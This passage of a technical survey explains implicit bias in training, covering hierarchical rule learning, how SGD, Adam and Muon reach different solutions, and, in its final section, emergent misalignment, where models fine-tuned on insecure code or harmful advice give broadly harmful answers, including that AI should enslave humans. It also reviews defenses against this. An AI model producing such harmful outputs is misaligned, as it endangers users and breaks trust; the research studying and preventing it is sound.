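The calculation shows that varied data can favour the hierarchical rule even if no single sentence rules out the linear one. The size of the advantage depends on how well the researchers wrote the grammars. Simplifying both with a search procedure improved the linear grammar's score to −1,051 and the hierarchical one's to −984, reducing the gap from 229 to 67. A better linear grammar might exist, though the hierarchical one stayed ahead under every setting of the prior they tried.

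The posterior depends only on the data, the grammars and the prior, not on gradient descent, so it can't explain why networks trained on the same data behave differently. With the 12-type dataset, for example, two-layer transformers followed the linear rule, while deeper ones followed neither the linear nor the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation between the posterior and what transformers learn. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, add that the account doesn't explain why transformers learn the hierarchical rule late in training or why some runs never settle on it.

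### Data composition and random seeds

Qin and colleagues trained six-layer language models on the question task with 50 random seeds for each dataset. They left the question examples unchanged and varied only the statements in the copying examples. In centre-embedded statements, a clause interrupts the main sentence, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". In right-branching statements, any extra clause comes at the end.

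| Statements to copy | Rule the models followed on test questions |
|---|---|
| None | Hierarchical rule in no run |
| Right-branching only | Neither rule, with scores near 25% |
| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | Linear |
| 99% centre-embedded, 1% right-branching | Hierarchical, but much less reliably than without the 1% |
| Centre-embedded only | Mostly hierarchical |

All the models were perfect on familiar kinds of question. Centre-embedded statements favour the hierarchical rule because a language model has to keep track of the main subject across the interrupting clause, whereas in right-branching statements it can usually rely on the nearest words. Models seem to need a few centre-embedded examples to learn even the linear rule, perhaps because the test sentences otherwise have a structure that the models have never seen.

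These results may help explain why models trained on speech to children failed to learn the hierarchical rule. Yedetore and colleagues trained their models to predict the next word, so that objective alone can't guarantee that a model learns the rule. The sentences in their corpus average five words, which leaves little room for a clause inside the subject, but neither study tested whether this caused the failure.

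The outcome also varied between seeds trained on the same data. Qin and colleagues measured instability as the average change in score between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Over 150 checkpoints, a run that jumps once from 0% to 100% averages about 0.7 percentage points, while a run that keeps swinging by 20 points averages 20. Every stable run ended at either 100% or 0%. Runs with intermediate scores were still moving between the rules, and they were more common when the copying examples mixed the two kinds of statement. An average score such as 76% can therefore combine runs that have learned the hierarchical rule with runs that are still moving between rules.

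The variety of sentence structures among the centre-embedded copying examples also mattered. With fewer than 5 distinct structures, models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had seen. Training was unstable with 5 to 20 structures, and models reliably learned the general rule with 50 or more. The experiments don't show why some seeds succeed and others fail, because each seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

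### Built-in memory and evidence from other languages

More recent work has tried to strengthen the hierarchical preference by changing the architecture. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) added a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. This suits nested clauses because the network can store the main subject when a clause interrupts it and retrieve it when the clause ends. Transformers with a stack that can represent many possible sentence structures at once had the best results across several tasks.

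In one case, a stack-augmented model produced the entire question correctly 32% of the time on average, where earlier work typically reported 0%. This figure isn't comparable with the 76% for ordinary language models, which measures only whether the first word was right, a much easier test. DuSell and Cotterell didn't give the networks any information about sentence structure, so the improvement suggests architecture can contribute to the bias.

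Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested whether a model can use evidence for the hierarchical rule in one language when it learns another. They trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 on a first language, with or without sentences that reveal how verbs agree with their subjects. They then continued training on English text with such sentences removed. The table gives accuracy on English agreement, where chance is 50%.

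| First language | Without the evidence | With the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The gains from other languages were small, and on a second, smaller test the German evidence lowered accuracy. Shared vocabulary was crucial, since the evidence no longer transferred when Yamaguchi and colleagues used English in both stages but gave the words different token numbers in each. The models of Qin and colleagues did carry sentence structure over from copying to forming questions, but both tasks used the same 72-token vocabulary. Those models may therefore have learned how particular words behave in nested sentences, rather than a preference for hierarchy that would extend to new words.

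## The same task under gradient descent, Adam and Muon

The optimiser can determine which solution a model reaches even when the data, architecture and loss stay the same. Dragutinović and colleagues show this with a task that involves counting around a cycle of eight numbers.

Each training sequence of 80 numbers starts at a random number from 1 to 8 and repeatedly adds a fixed skip, with 1 following 8. For example, starting at 7 with a skip of 3 gives 7, 2, 5, 8, 3 and so on. The training sequences use skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The test sequences use a skip of −2, as in 7, 5, 3, 1, 7.

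A model can fit the training data by learning each of the five skips separately, but then it has no basis for continuing the test sequences. It can also learn a procedure that works for any skip. For example, every sequence repeats after at most eight steps, so a model could find the current number earlier in the sequence and copy the number that followed it.

The researchers trained a transformer with two layers, each with two softmax heads and no feed-forward layer, using squared error. With SGD, its loss on the unseen skip of −2 fell nearly as low as its loss on 2, which was in the training data. With Muon, it learned the training skips but did poorly on −2. Adam and AdamW also seemed to fail on −2. The researchers plotted these losses without listing final values, so the comparison is qualitative.

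The trained weights differed too. The SGD model's weights had effectively low rank, and one of its heads contributed more than the other, while the Muon model used both heads more equally. Dragutinović and colleagues infer that the SGD model learned what the skips have in common, while the Muon model learned them more separately. They don't establish which procedure the SGD model follows.

SGD's success depends on details of the experiment:

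| Change | SGD on the unseen skip | Muon on the unseen skip |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out −1 instead of −2 | Succeeds | Fails |
| Three or four heads per layer | Succeeds | Fails |
| Heads of rank 8 or 4 instead of 12 | Fails | – |
| Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2 | – | Fails |
| Cross-entropy loss | Fails, and the training eventually diverges | Fails |
| Layer normalisation without trained weights | Fails | Fails |
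| Added feed-forward layers | Fails | Fails |

The last three changes make the model more like a language model, and each removes SGD's advantage. The experiment therefore shows that the optimiser can determine the outcome, but it is weak evidence that SGD would generalise better in an ordinary transformer.

### Why gradient descent learns one component at a time

If the gradient has singular values 3 and 1, gradient descent changes the weights three times as much along the first singular direction as along the second. Muon replaces both values with roughly 1, so it changes the weights about equally along both directions.

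With a ratio of 3 to 1, gradient descent learns the directions one after another when the model multiplies two trained matrices, as attention does with queries and keys. The ratio alone doesn't produce this order. In a linear model with a single weight matrix and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the gradient along each direction shrinks as the weights approach their target, and both directions are half learned at the same moment.

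Suppose each component of the solution is a product uv of two weights that start equal and very small, and its target is s. Under gradient flow on the squared error,

rate of change of u = v·(s − uv)

rate of change of uv = 2·uv·(s − uv)

While uv is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2s, so a component with a target of 3 grows at three times the rate of one with a target of 1. Under a simplified Muon, u and v both grow at a constant rate of 1, so their product is t² at time t, regardless of the target, until it reaches s.

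In the table, gradient flow starts from a product of 0.0001 and Muon starts from zero. Their times aren't comparable, because the size of Muon's steps doesn't depend on the size of the gradient.

| Optimiser | Time | Component with target 3 | Component with target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0007 |
| Gradient flow | 2 | 2.53 | 0.005 |
| Gradient flow | 3 | 3.00 | 0.04 |
| Gradient flow | 6 | 3.00 | 0.94 |
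| Simplified Muon | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Simplified Muon | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simplified Muon | 1.73 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

At time 3, gradient flow has learned the strong component and almost nothing of the weak one. Muon never passes through such a stage, and it finishes learning the weak component first. It is faster because it avoids the plateaus of saddle-to-saddle dynamics, but it also skips the simpler intermediate solutions.

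Dragutinović and colleagues state this result for two-layer linear networks and credit the part about Muon to earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues. The proof uses spectral gradient descent, a version of Muon with exact singular values and no momentum. It assumes that the initial weights are tiny and aligned with the components.

### Heads that grow together

Dragutinović and colleagues then prove a similar result for the linear-attention model that learns regression from examples in its prompt. Under gradient flow, the model learns its heads one after another, but under spectral gradient flow they all grow at the same constant rate. Each head stops growing when its value weight reaches λ^(−1/3), where λ is the variance of its input direction. With variances of 1 and 0.5, the two heads finish at times 1 and 1.26.

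The theorem assumes one head per input direction, with rank-one key and query matrices in each head. The keys of all the heads are stacked into one matrix and the queries into another, and Muon orthogonalises the update to each stacked matrix by setting its singular values to 1. Each head must also start out aligned with its own direction. This assumption is more restrictive for Muon than for gradient descent, which aligns small heads by itself, because Muon grows each head's vectors equally along all the directions.

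In simulations without the alignment assumption, the heads still grew together under Muon. With 20 heads and only two input directions, gradient descent used as many heads as the task required and left the others near zero, while Muon used all 20.

Another experiment suggests why simultaneous learning might prevent a model from finding shared structure. A linear network received one of four numbers from one of seven sources, each of which encoded the numbers differently, and sent its answer to one of seven outputs. The correct answer depended only on the number. All 49 combinations of source and output passed through the same middle layer, but training covered only 14 of them. The network trained with SGD answered correctly for all 49. With spectral gradient descent, it learned the 14 training combinations but did poorly on the rest. The middle layer had a rank of about 4 after SGD, matching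 the four numbers, and a much higher effective rank after spectral gradient descent.

Under gradient descent, a component of the middle layer that serves many combinations receives a gradient from all of them, so it outgrows components that serve only one. Muon's orthogonalisation removes this advantage by giving every component a step of the same size. In the cycle task, whatever the five skips have in common could grow faster under SGD for the same reason.

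The evidence for this explanation in the transformer is mixed. Dragutinović and colleagues suggest that Muon stores related skips in separate heads, but it still failed when each layer had only one head, so separation between heads can't be the full explanation. They tested the role of order more directly by making AdamW update one head at a time, and the key and query weights within each head one row at a time. The model then did better on the unseen skip than with plain AdamW, although success varied greatly with the learning rate. Introducing the skips in stages didn't help Muon.

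### A margin for each optimiser

Optimisers can also differ in the solution they approach after unlimited training. On separable data, gradient descent turns the weights of a linear model towards the direction with the largest margin for a given Euclidean length. Other optimisers also favour a large margin, but under different measures of weight size.

Each optimiser approximately takes the step that lowers the loss most within a limit on the step's size. If the limit applies to the largest change in any one weight, the best step is sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, up or down. Adam comes close to this when gradients change slowly, because dividing each gradient by its recent typical size leaves little more than its sign. If the limit applies to the update's largest singular value, the best step sets all singular values to the maximum, as Muon does.

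| Optimiser | Measure of weight size in the margin |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length (for a matrix, the Frobenius norm) |
| Sign descent, and full-batch Adam with a negligible stability constant | Largest absolute value of any weight |
| Idealised Muon, with exact orthogonalisation | Largest singular value (the spectral norm) |

For a single positive example (3, 4), gradient descent approaches the direction (0.6, 0.8), which is parallel to the example. If each weight's absolute value is capped instead, the direction with the largest margin is (1, 1), because both weights can reach the cap at once.

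| Direction | Score at Euclidean length 1 | Score when the largest weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 6.25 |
| (1, 1) | 4.95 | 7 |

Both directions classify the example correctly, but they can give different classes for a new input. For (1, −0.9), the first gives a score of −0.12 and the second gives 0.1.

Illustrating the spectral margin requires a matrix input, such as the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The solution with the best Frobenius margin is proportional to this input, while the solution with the best spectral margin is proportional to the identity matrix.

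### When Adam's margin changes

Adam adds a small constant ε (10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch) to its denominator to prevent division by zero. On separable data the gradients go to zero, so they eventually become much smaller than ε. The denominator is then almost the same for every weight, and Adam's updates become proportional to the gradient. Full-batch Adam therefore ends up maximising the Euclidean margin for any positive ε.

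Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculate how long this takes. They use full-batch Adam with step sizes that shrink like t^(−a), where a lies between 1/3 and 1. For a below 1, the updates start to follow the gradient after a time that grows like

(log 1/ε)^(1/(1−a))

At that point, the classifier still has almost the best possible largest-coordinate margin. The time it needs to reach a larger Euclidean margin than any classifier with the best largest-coordinate margin can have grows like a power of 1/ε. With a = 1/2, reducing ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ roughly quadruples the time to reach that point but roughly squares the time to reach the larger Euclidean margin. With a = 1, the time to reach that point grows like a power of 1/ε, and the time to reach the larger Euclidean margin grows exponentially.

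The second change takes so long because the weights are already large when the updates change, with a size proportional to log 1/ε. Noticeably changing their direction requires a movement of similar size, but the gradients are by then so small that further movement grows only as the logarithm of the accumulated step sizes.

The change in direction happens after the model has fitted every training example, and it can improve or worsen accuracy on new data. Fan and Szepesvári connect this change to grokking and its reverse. Gronich and Vardi leave the constant out of their analysis because it is usually negligible throughout practical training, so the late phase may not matter for most models.

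The batch size also matters. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, study Adam without the stability constant when each step uses a single example. One of their datasets has four positive examples:

(1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4)

The four coordinates of each example have the same absolute value. The gradient on a single example is a multiple of that example, so Adam's running average of squared gradients is the same for every weight. Dividing by its square root rescales the step without changing its direction. In the full-batch gradient, the examples partly cancel in some coordinates, so the denominators differ between weights.

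Single-example Adam provably converges to the Euclidean direction on data of this kind, if the loss goes to zero and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. For the four examples, that direction is (19, 13, 11, 5). Full-batch Adam maximises the largest-coordinate margin. Several directions achieve that maximum here, including (1, 1, 1, 0).

Most datasets lack this structure. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, single-example Adam converged to neither direction, though it came closer to the Euclidean one. Baek and colleagues characterise the direction reached by a simplified version of Adam that averages squared gradients over a very long history. This direction maximises a margin under a measure of weight size that depends on the data.

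Sign descent with momentum, called Signum, keeps its largest-coordinate bias at any batch size if the momentum parameter is close enough to 1. SGD also keeps the Euclidean bias of gradient descent. So Adam's sensitivity to batch size comes from averaging squared gradients, not from small batches in general.

### When Muon loses its spectral bias

Idealised Muon computes the singular values of each update exactly and sets them all to 1. This takes a lot of computation for large matrices, so practical Muon approximates it. It divides the update by its Frobenius norm plus a small constant (10⁻⁷ by default), then runs five Newton–Schulz iterations, each of which applies a polynomial that moves the singular values towards 1.

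*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that this approximation changes the limit on separable data. With a fixed number of rounds and a positive constant, Muon maximises the Frobenius margin, as gradient descent does.

The reason is similar to Adam's. In Muon's standard polynomial, each round multiplies a very small singular value by 3.4445, so five rounds multiply it by about 485. Suppose the gradient's singular values have fallen to 3 × 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹². Muon divides these by roughly 10⁻⁷, giving 0.00003 and 0.00001, and the five rounds raise them to about 0.015 and 0.005. The ratio is still 3 to 1, so Muon takes a gradient-descent step. The proof shows that the remaining differences from gradient descent add up to a finite total, which doesn't affect the weights' final direction because the weights grow without limit.

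Wu and colleagues also vary the parts of the approximation separately, mostly without momentum. "Cubic" refers to a simpler polynomial that converges to exact orthogonalisation when applied repeatedly.

| Rounds | Constant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Positive | Frobenius margin, for both polynomials |
| Fixed | Zero | Can be neither margin, for both polynomials |
| Growing with the logarithm of training time | Positive | Spectral margin, for the cubic polynomial |
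| Growing with the logarithm of training time | Random and scaled to the gradient | Spectral margin, for the standard polynomial |

Whether the standard polynomial can recover the spectral margin with a fixed positive constant is still open.

The main theorem requires a very small learning rate, at most about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ with logistic loss, examples of Frobenius norm 1 and Muon's default settings. Dragutinović and colleagues used 0.0003 in the cycle task. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on the diagonal example with entries 2 and 1, training with a learning rate of 0.05 still moved towards the Frobenius direction over 500,000 updates, and did so sooner when the constant was larger. The result concerns full-batch linear classification, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether large networks show anything similar late in training.

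The late change also doesn't explain the cycle task, where Muon starts to differ from SGD while the model is still learning. The approximation hardly affects that stage if the gradients are far above 10⁻⁷.

### Homogeneous networks and attention

Gronich and Vardi extend the margin results to homogeneous networks, whose output scales with a power of the weights' size. For Muon, the weights' size is measured by the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix, for Adam and Signum by the largest absolute value of any weight, and for gradient descent with momentum by the Euclidean length of the weights. When Muon trains some weights and Adam the others, the measure combines those of Muon and Adam.

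They assume a smooth network, a learning rate that decays towards zero, exact orthogonalisation in Muon and no stability constant in Adam. They also assume that the weights converge in direction, with a positive margin. As with gradient descent, the result guarantees only that this direction meets the necessary conditions for a maximal margin.

*Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (Julistiono, Tarzanagh and Azizan, 2024) studies softmax attention trained with a family of mirror descent optimisers that generalises gradient descent. Mirror descent transforms the weights, subtracts the gradient from the transformed values, and transforms the result back. In this family, the transformation raises the absolute value of each weight to the power p − 1 and keeps its sign. When p = 2, the transformation leaves the weights unchanged, so the method is ordinary gradient descent.

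A linear model trained on the example (3, 4) shows the effect. If its weights start at zero, the transformed weights are always a multiple of (3, 4), so the second weight is (4/3)^(1/(p−1)) times the first.

| p | Second weight divided by the first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 17.8 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.15 |
| Very large | Close to 1 |

Values of p near 1 lead to sparse weights, while large values lead towards the direction that sign descent favours.

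Julistiono and colleagues prove a similar result for the merged query-key matrix W in the token-selection model, with the prediction head fixed. Under mirror descent, W converges in direction to the solution of an attention SVM that measures the size of W by the sum of the p-th powers of its entries' absolute values. As with gradient descent, training has to start close enough to a locally optimal choice of tokens. They also report that mirror descent generalised and selected tokens better than gradient descent in experiments on real data, including models with several heads and layers.

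In the diagonal attention model of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, gradient flow brings one component to full size while the next is still tiny. We can work out that sign descent would make components appear together if their weights start at the same size, because it uses only the sign of each gradient and so grows those weights at the same speed. Gradual rank increase therefore depends on the optimiser as well as on small initial weights.

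### When the margin affects accuracy

*From Geometry to Generalization* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) proves that a different margin can change accuracy on new data in a linear classifier with many classes. In its data, each class is a cloud of points around a random centre, and the number of classes grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The paper compares full-batch Adam and exact Muon with row normalisation, which rescales the update for each class's weights to length 1.

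Row normalisation turns each class's weights towards the centre of that class, which is the best direction for telling the clouds apart. Adam keeps only the signs of the centre's coordinates, which leaves an average angle of about 37 degrees between the weights and the centre. Muon equalises the singular values of the matrix of centres, which also distorts the directions. Row normalisation is therefore more accurate than Adam or Muon on new points, although all three error rates go to zero as the number of dimensions grows.

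Adam can be more accurate than row normalisation on data whose spread differs from one coordinate axis to another, if the class centres and the noise have similar spread along each axis. Applying the same random rotation to the centres and the noise restores row normalisation's advantage. The rotation preserves Euclidean lengths and singular values but changes the coordinates, on which Adam's margin depends.

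### Rare associations and spurious features

Learning every component at once can help a model learn rare facts. A fact that appears rarely in the training data contributes little to the average gradient, so its component has a small singular value. In the two-layer linear model, gradient descent takes about 100 times as long to learn a component that is 100 times weaker, whereas Muon takes no longer than it does for a strong component.

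Wang and colleagues tested this in 2026 on questions about biographical facts that appeared with different frequencies. Dragutinović and colleagues report that a transformer trained with Muon did better on this task than one trained with Adam. Vasudeva and colleagues found that models trained with Muon learned common and rare classes more evenly than models trained with other optimisers. In these cases the model has to learn each fact or class separately, so a shared rule helps less.

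A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Earlier work argued that SGD relies on such features more than Adam or Muon do, because the features are often simple and SGD is biased towards simplicity. Dragutinović and colleagues found that whether it does depends on the feature's strength. They trained a small convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, adding to each image one bright pixel whose position depended on the digit. The network could then classify the training images from the digit's shape, the pixel or both.

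They tested the models on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. At the standard brightness, the model trained with SGD relied mainly on the shape throughout training. The model trained with Muon began to rely on the pixel earlier and ended up relying on it more than on the shape. Simple classifiers could recover both features from the internal vectors of either model, so both models had learned both features but relied on them to different degrees.

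When the pixel was faint, SGD reached higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel. As the pixel became brighter, Muon overtook SGD. This fits the theory, in which SGD first learns whichever feature is stronger. SGD therefore relies little on the pixel when the shape is stronger. Once the pixel is stronger, SGD relies mostly on it, while Muon still learns some of the shape. When only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel, SGD again did better than Muon with a faint pixel and lost more accuracy with a bright one.

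The comparison uses each run's best checkpoint, which the researchers chose using the test images. Someone who didn't know about the spurious feature couldn't choose that checkpoint, so these peak accuracies may overstate what any of the optimisers would achieve in practice.

### Large language models

Muon is already used to train large models. Dragutinović and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026. They also cite the 2026 report on GLM-5, another large language model, whose developers found that Muon worked better when applied to each attention head separately than to all the heads in a layer at once. That choice affects which components receive equal steps, but nobody has yet connected it to the solutions these models learn.

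There is little evidence about implicit bias at this scale. Dragutinović and colleagues say their work doesn't answer the question, and all their experiments ran on a single graphics card within minutes. They cite one language-model study, by Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in which GPT-2 memorised more when trained and fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam or SGD. Kim and colleagues report that experiments on the last layer of a language model support their predicted advantage for row normalisation.

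The margin theorems are also hard to apply to language models. They describe weights that grow forever on separable data, whereas text has positive entropy and developers usually add weight decay. Weight decay doesn't necessarily remove the optimiser's influence. Gronich and Vardi cite a proof by Xie and Li that the limits of AdamW satisfy the necessary conditions for minimising the loss under a bound on the largest weight. Adam's measure of size, the largest weight, therefore still applies, but as a constraint instead of in a margin.

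Researchers can't yet repeat the cycle-task comparison on a large language model because training with plain SGD is too unstable at that scale. In practice, developers choose between Adam and Muon, and models trained with either one failed to extrapolate to the unseen skip in the cycle task.

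## Fine-tuning a language model on narrow harmful data

In most of the tasks so far, training starts from random weights. Fine-tuning takes a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text and trains it further on a smaller dataset. The solution the model reaches depends partly on what it learned earlier.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The model also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. They called this effect emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not show this effect.

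Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced a stronger effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Each example pairs an innocent question with a harmful answer. After fine-tuning on one of these datasets, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave harmful answers to general questions 18% to 39% of the time, compared with 6% for a similar model trained on insecure code. A language model judged the answers. All nine models they tested, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, showed some emergent misalignment.

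A model can fit the medical examples by learning to give bad advice either about medicine alone or about everything. The training data contain only medical questions, so they don't rule out either solution.

### Forcing the narrow solution

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) set out to train a model that gives bad advice only about medicine. They used a 48-layer Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice.

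They first tried adding good advice from other domains. The model still became generally misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. With a smaller share, the model was no longer generally misaligned, but it also hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

A penalty on changed behaviour in other domains worked better. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel question in a field such as finance, with a good and a bad answer. During training, the penalty used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities on these texts moved from the original model's. The model could therefore change its medical answers freely, but changes in other domains increased the training loss.

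| Training data and objective | Harmful answers to medical questions | Harmful answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice | Below 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

The penalty had to be strong because, with a weaker one, the model could appear harmless on general questions but become misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained weights. The model had still learned the general solution, but too weakly to affect its answers before scaling. The comparisons below use only models that stayed narrow under this scaling.

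### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues trained narrow and general solutions in three forms, all at layer 24. The simplest is a steering vector, a single trained vector added to the layer's activations. The other two are LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, which leave the original weights fixed and add a trained low-rank matrix to them.

To measure efficiency, they rescaled each solution to a range of norms and recorded its loss on the medical training data. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss. Even at its best norm, each narrow solution had a higher loss than the general solution of the same form.

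For stability, they replaced the trained weights x with

√(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. With ε = 0.1, the solution keeps 99.5% of its original component and gains noise about a tenth of its size. The loss of the narrow solutions rose faster at every noise level, in all three forms. This is related to the flatness that Liu, Xie and colleagues measured in pre-training. It may not be fully independent of efficiency, however. The formula preserves the norm only if y is as long as x, in which case a solution with a larger norm also receives more noise.

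In the last test, they trained steering vectors and LoRA adapters to the narrow solution, then removed the penalty and continued training. Both reverted to general misalignment. So, at least in these runs, the narrow solution lasted only while the penalty was applied.

### How a small norm can favour the general solution

A model with two trainable weights, g and m, shows how the preference could arise. Suppose that in the original model both weights are zero and the harmful answer to every question scores 5 points below the harmless one. Each unit increase in g adds 3 points to the harmful answer's score on all questions, while each unit increase in m adds 1 point on medical questions only.

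| | General solution | Narrow solution, same norm | Narrow solution, same medical lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (g, m) | (3, 1) | (0, 3.16) | (0, 10) |
| Norm | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |
| Harmful answer's lead on medical questions | 5 | −1.84 | 5 |
| Logistic loss on medical questions | 0.007 | 1.99 | 0.007 |
| Harmful answer's lead on other questions | 4 | −5 | −5 |

The training data contain only medical questions, so every gradient points along (3, 1). Gradient descent gives harmful answers a lead of 5 on medical questions with the smallest possible change in the weights, and harmful answers also take the lead on other questions. A strong penalty on changes to the model's answers to those other questions would hold g at zero, so m alone would have to produce the medical lead. If training then continued without the penalty, g would start to grow again.

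The example assumes that the general weight has three times the effect of the medical weight. In a real model, any such advantage has to come from earlier training.

### The pre-trained starting point

Soligo and colleagues suggest that language models learn a broad and efficiently represented concept of misalignment during pre-training. Fine-tuning can then strengthen this concept more easily than it can build a new rule for medicine alone. In their experiments, the general solution moved the output probabilities about twice as far from the original model's as the narrow solution did, even on medical questions. They think this may mean that the general direction has an unusually large influence on later layers. It is not yet known why pre-training would produce such a direction.

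*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives evidence that fine-tuning uses something already in the model. It identifies a small set of directions in the model's activations and removes them at every step of fine-tuning, which prevents broad misalignment from developing. Removing the same number of random directions leaves the rate of broad misalignment at 27.5%. Adding the identified directions to the original model produces broad misalignment without any fine-tuning.

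*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a related account based on sensitivity to small weight changes. In this account, a model's aligned behaviour depends on a few sharp directions in weight space, and the damage grows with the square of the movement along them. The paper's theorem describes how much damage such movement does, but it doesn't establish that fine-tuning will move the weights in those directions.

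The general solution might also have a lower loss because the narrow one has to recognise medical questions. Suppose a narrow model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.9 on the 98% of medical questions it recognises and 0.0001 on the 2% it misses. Its average loss is 0.29. A general model that always gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, although it gives that answer a lower probability on average. However, language models should recognise medical questions easily, which weakens this conjecture. A model could also treat doubtful cases as medical without becoming harmful on everything else.

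### Where the margin analogy stops

The efficiency test compares losses at equal norm, as the regularisation path does in Tarzanagh and colleagues' attention model. But the margin theorems describe training that continues indefinitely, so that the weights grow without limit and their starting point eventually stops affecting their direction. Fine-tuning is much shorter. For example, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained each model for only 43 steps in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

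The norm also has a different meaning here because it measures the change from the pre-trained model, so the starting point determines which solutions count as small. Linear regression with squared error is a closer parallel, since gradient descent ends at the solution nearest to its starting point among those that fit the data. That theorem doesn't carry over directly to a transformer, where the effect of one weight depends on the others.

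Theory about training from pre-trained weights mainly covers simpler networks. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) shows that pre-training changes the implicit bias through the features it has selected and the signs of their coefficients. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, find four regimes, depending on the initial weights. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let a network reuse and refine its pre-trained features, which helps when the new task needs only some of them. Their experiments include transformers trained on modular arithmetic, but neither paper concerns harmful data.

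The general solutions had a lower loss than the narrow ones, which may explain part of the preference for general misalignment. That part wouldn't be implicit bias, which selects among solutions with equal training loss. The comparison is also imperfect because the penalty shaped the narrow solutions and may have kept training from reaching better ones. Rescaling can't correct for this because it changes a solution's size but not its direction.

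Low-rank adapters could favour a general solution, since they restrict how the weights can change. Turner and colleagues tested this by training all the weights of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It still gave harmful answers to up to 36% of general questions after one pass through the data. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 10% only after three passes.

### Searching for better-aligned minima

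If several solutions fit the harmful data, a different path through training might lead to a less misaligned one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a solution in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by varying the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, with learning rates that decayed smoothly, restarted after decaying, or repeatedly rose and fell.

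Some runs had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 100, than another run. The largest such gap in alignment score was about 17 points on a test of only 24 questions, but about 4 points on 200 general questions and about 2 on 320 questions about harmful topics. The 17-point gap was therefore probably noise. Runs with a lower training loss tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment score on the 320 questions.

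This search covered one model, one dataset and a limited set of schedules, and many of the loss curves were very similar. It doesn't rule out better-aligned solutions. Soligo and colleagues found narrow solutions, but only by changing the training objective.

Changing the data can also work. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) added harmless examples equal to 5% of the training data. They chose examples that misaligned models predicted much worse than an aligned model did, so the general solution no longer fitted the data as well. They also tested a penalty that discourages both solutions, the KL divergence computed on the harmful training data. The table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical advice.

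| Safeguard | Harmful answers to general questions | Harmful answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.5% | 52.4% |

Each figure comes from a single run. The penalty also prevented the model from learning an arithmetic task in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings, while the added examples did not.

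Stopping fine-tuning early can also prevent emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during fine-tuning on insecure code and compared each model with one trained on secure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 without any significant increase in misalignment. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

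This timing is hard to explain if general misalignment is simply the easiest way to learn the task, since the misalignment should then develop as the model learns the task. But a small amount of misalignment could have gone undetected at the early checkpoints. Only 2 of the 12 open models in the study became misaligned with both random seeds, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Turner and colleagues found the effect in much smaller models, but mostly by training on harmful advice instead of code.

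### Predicting which questions are affected

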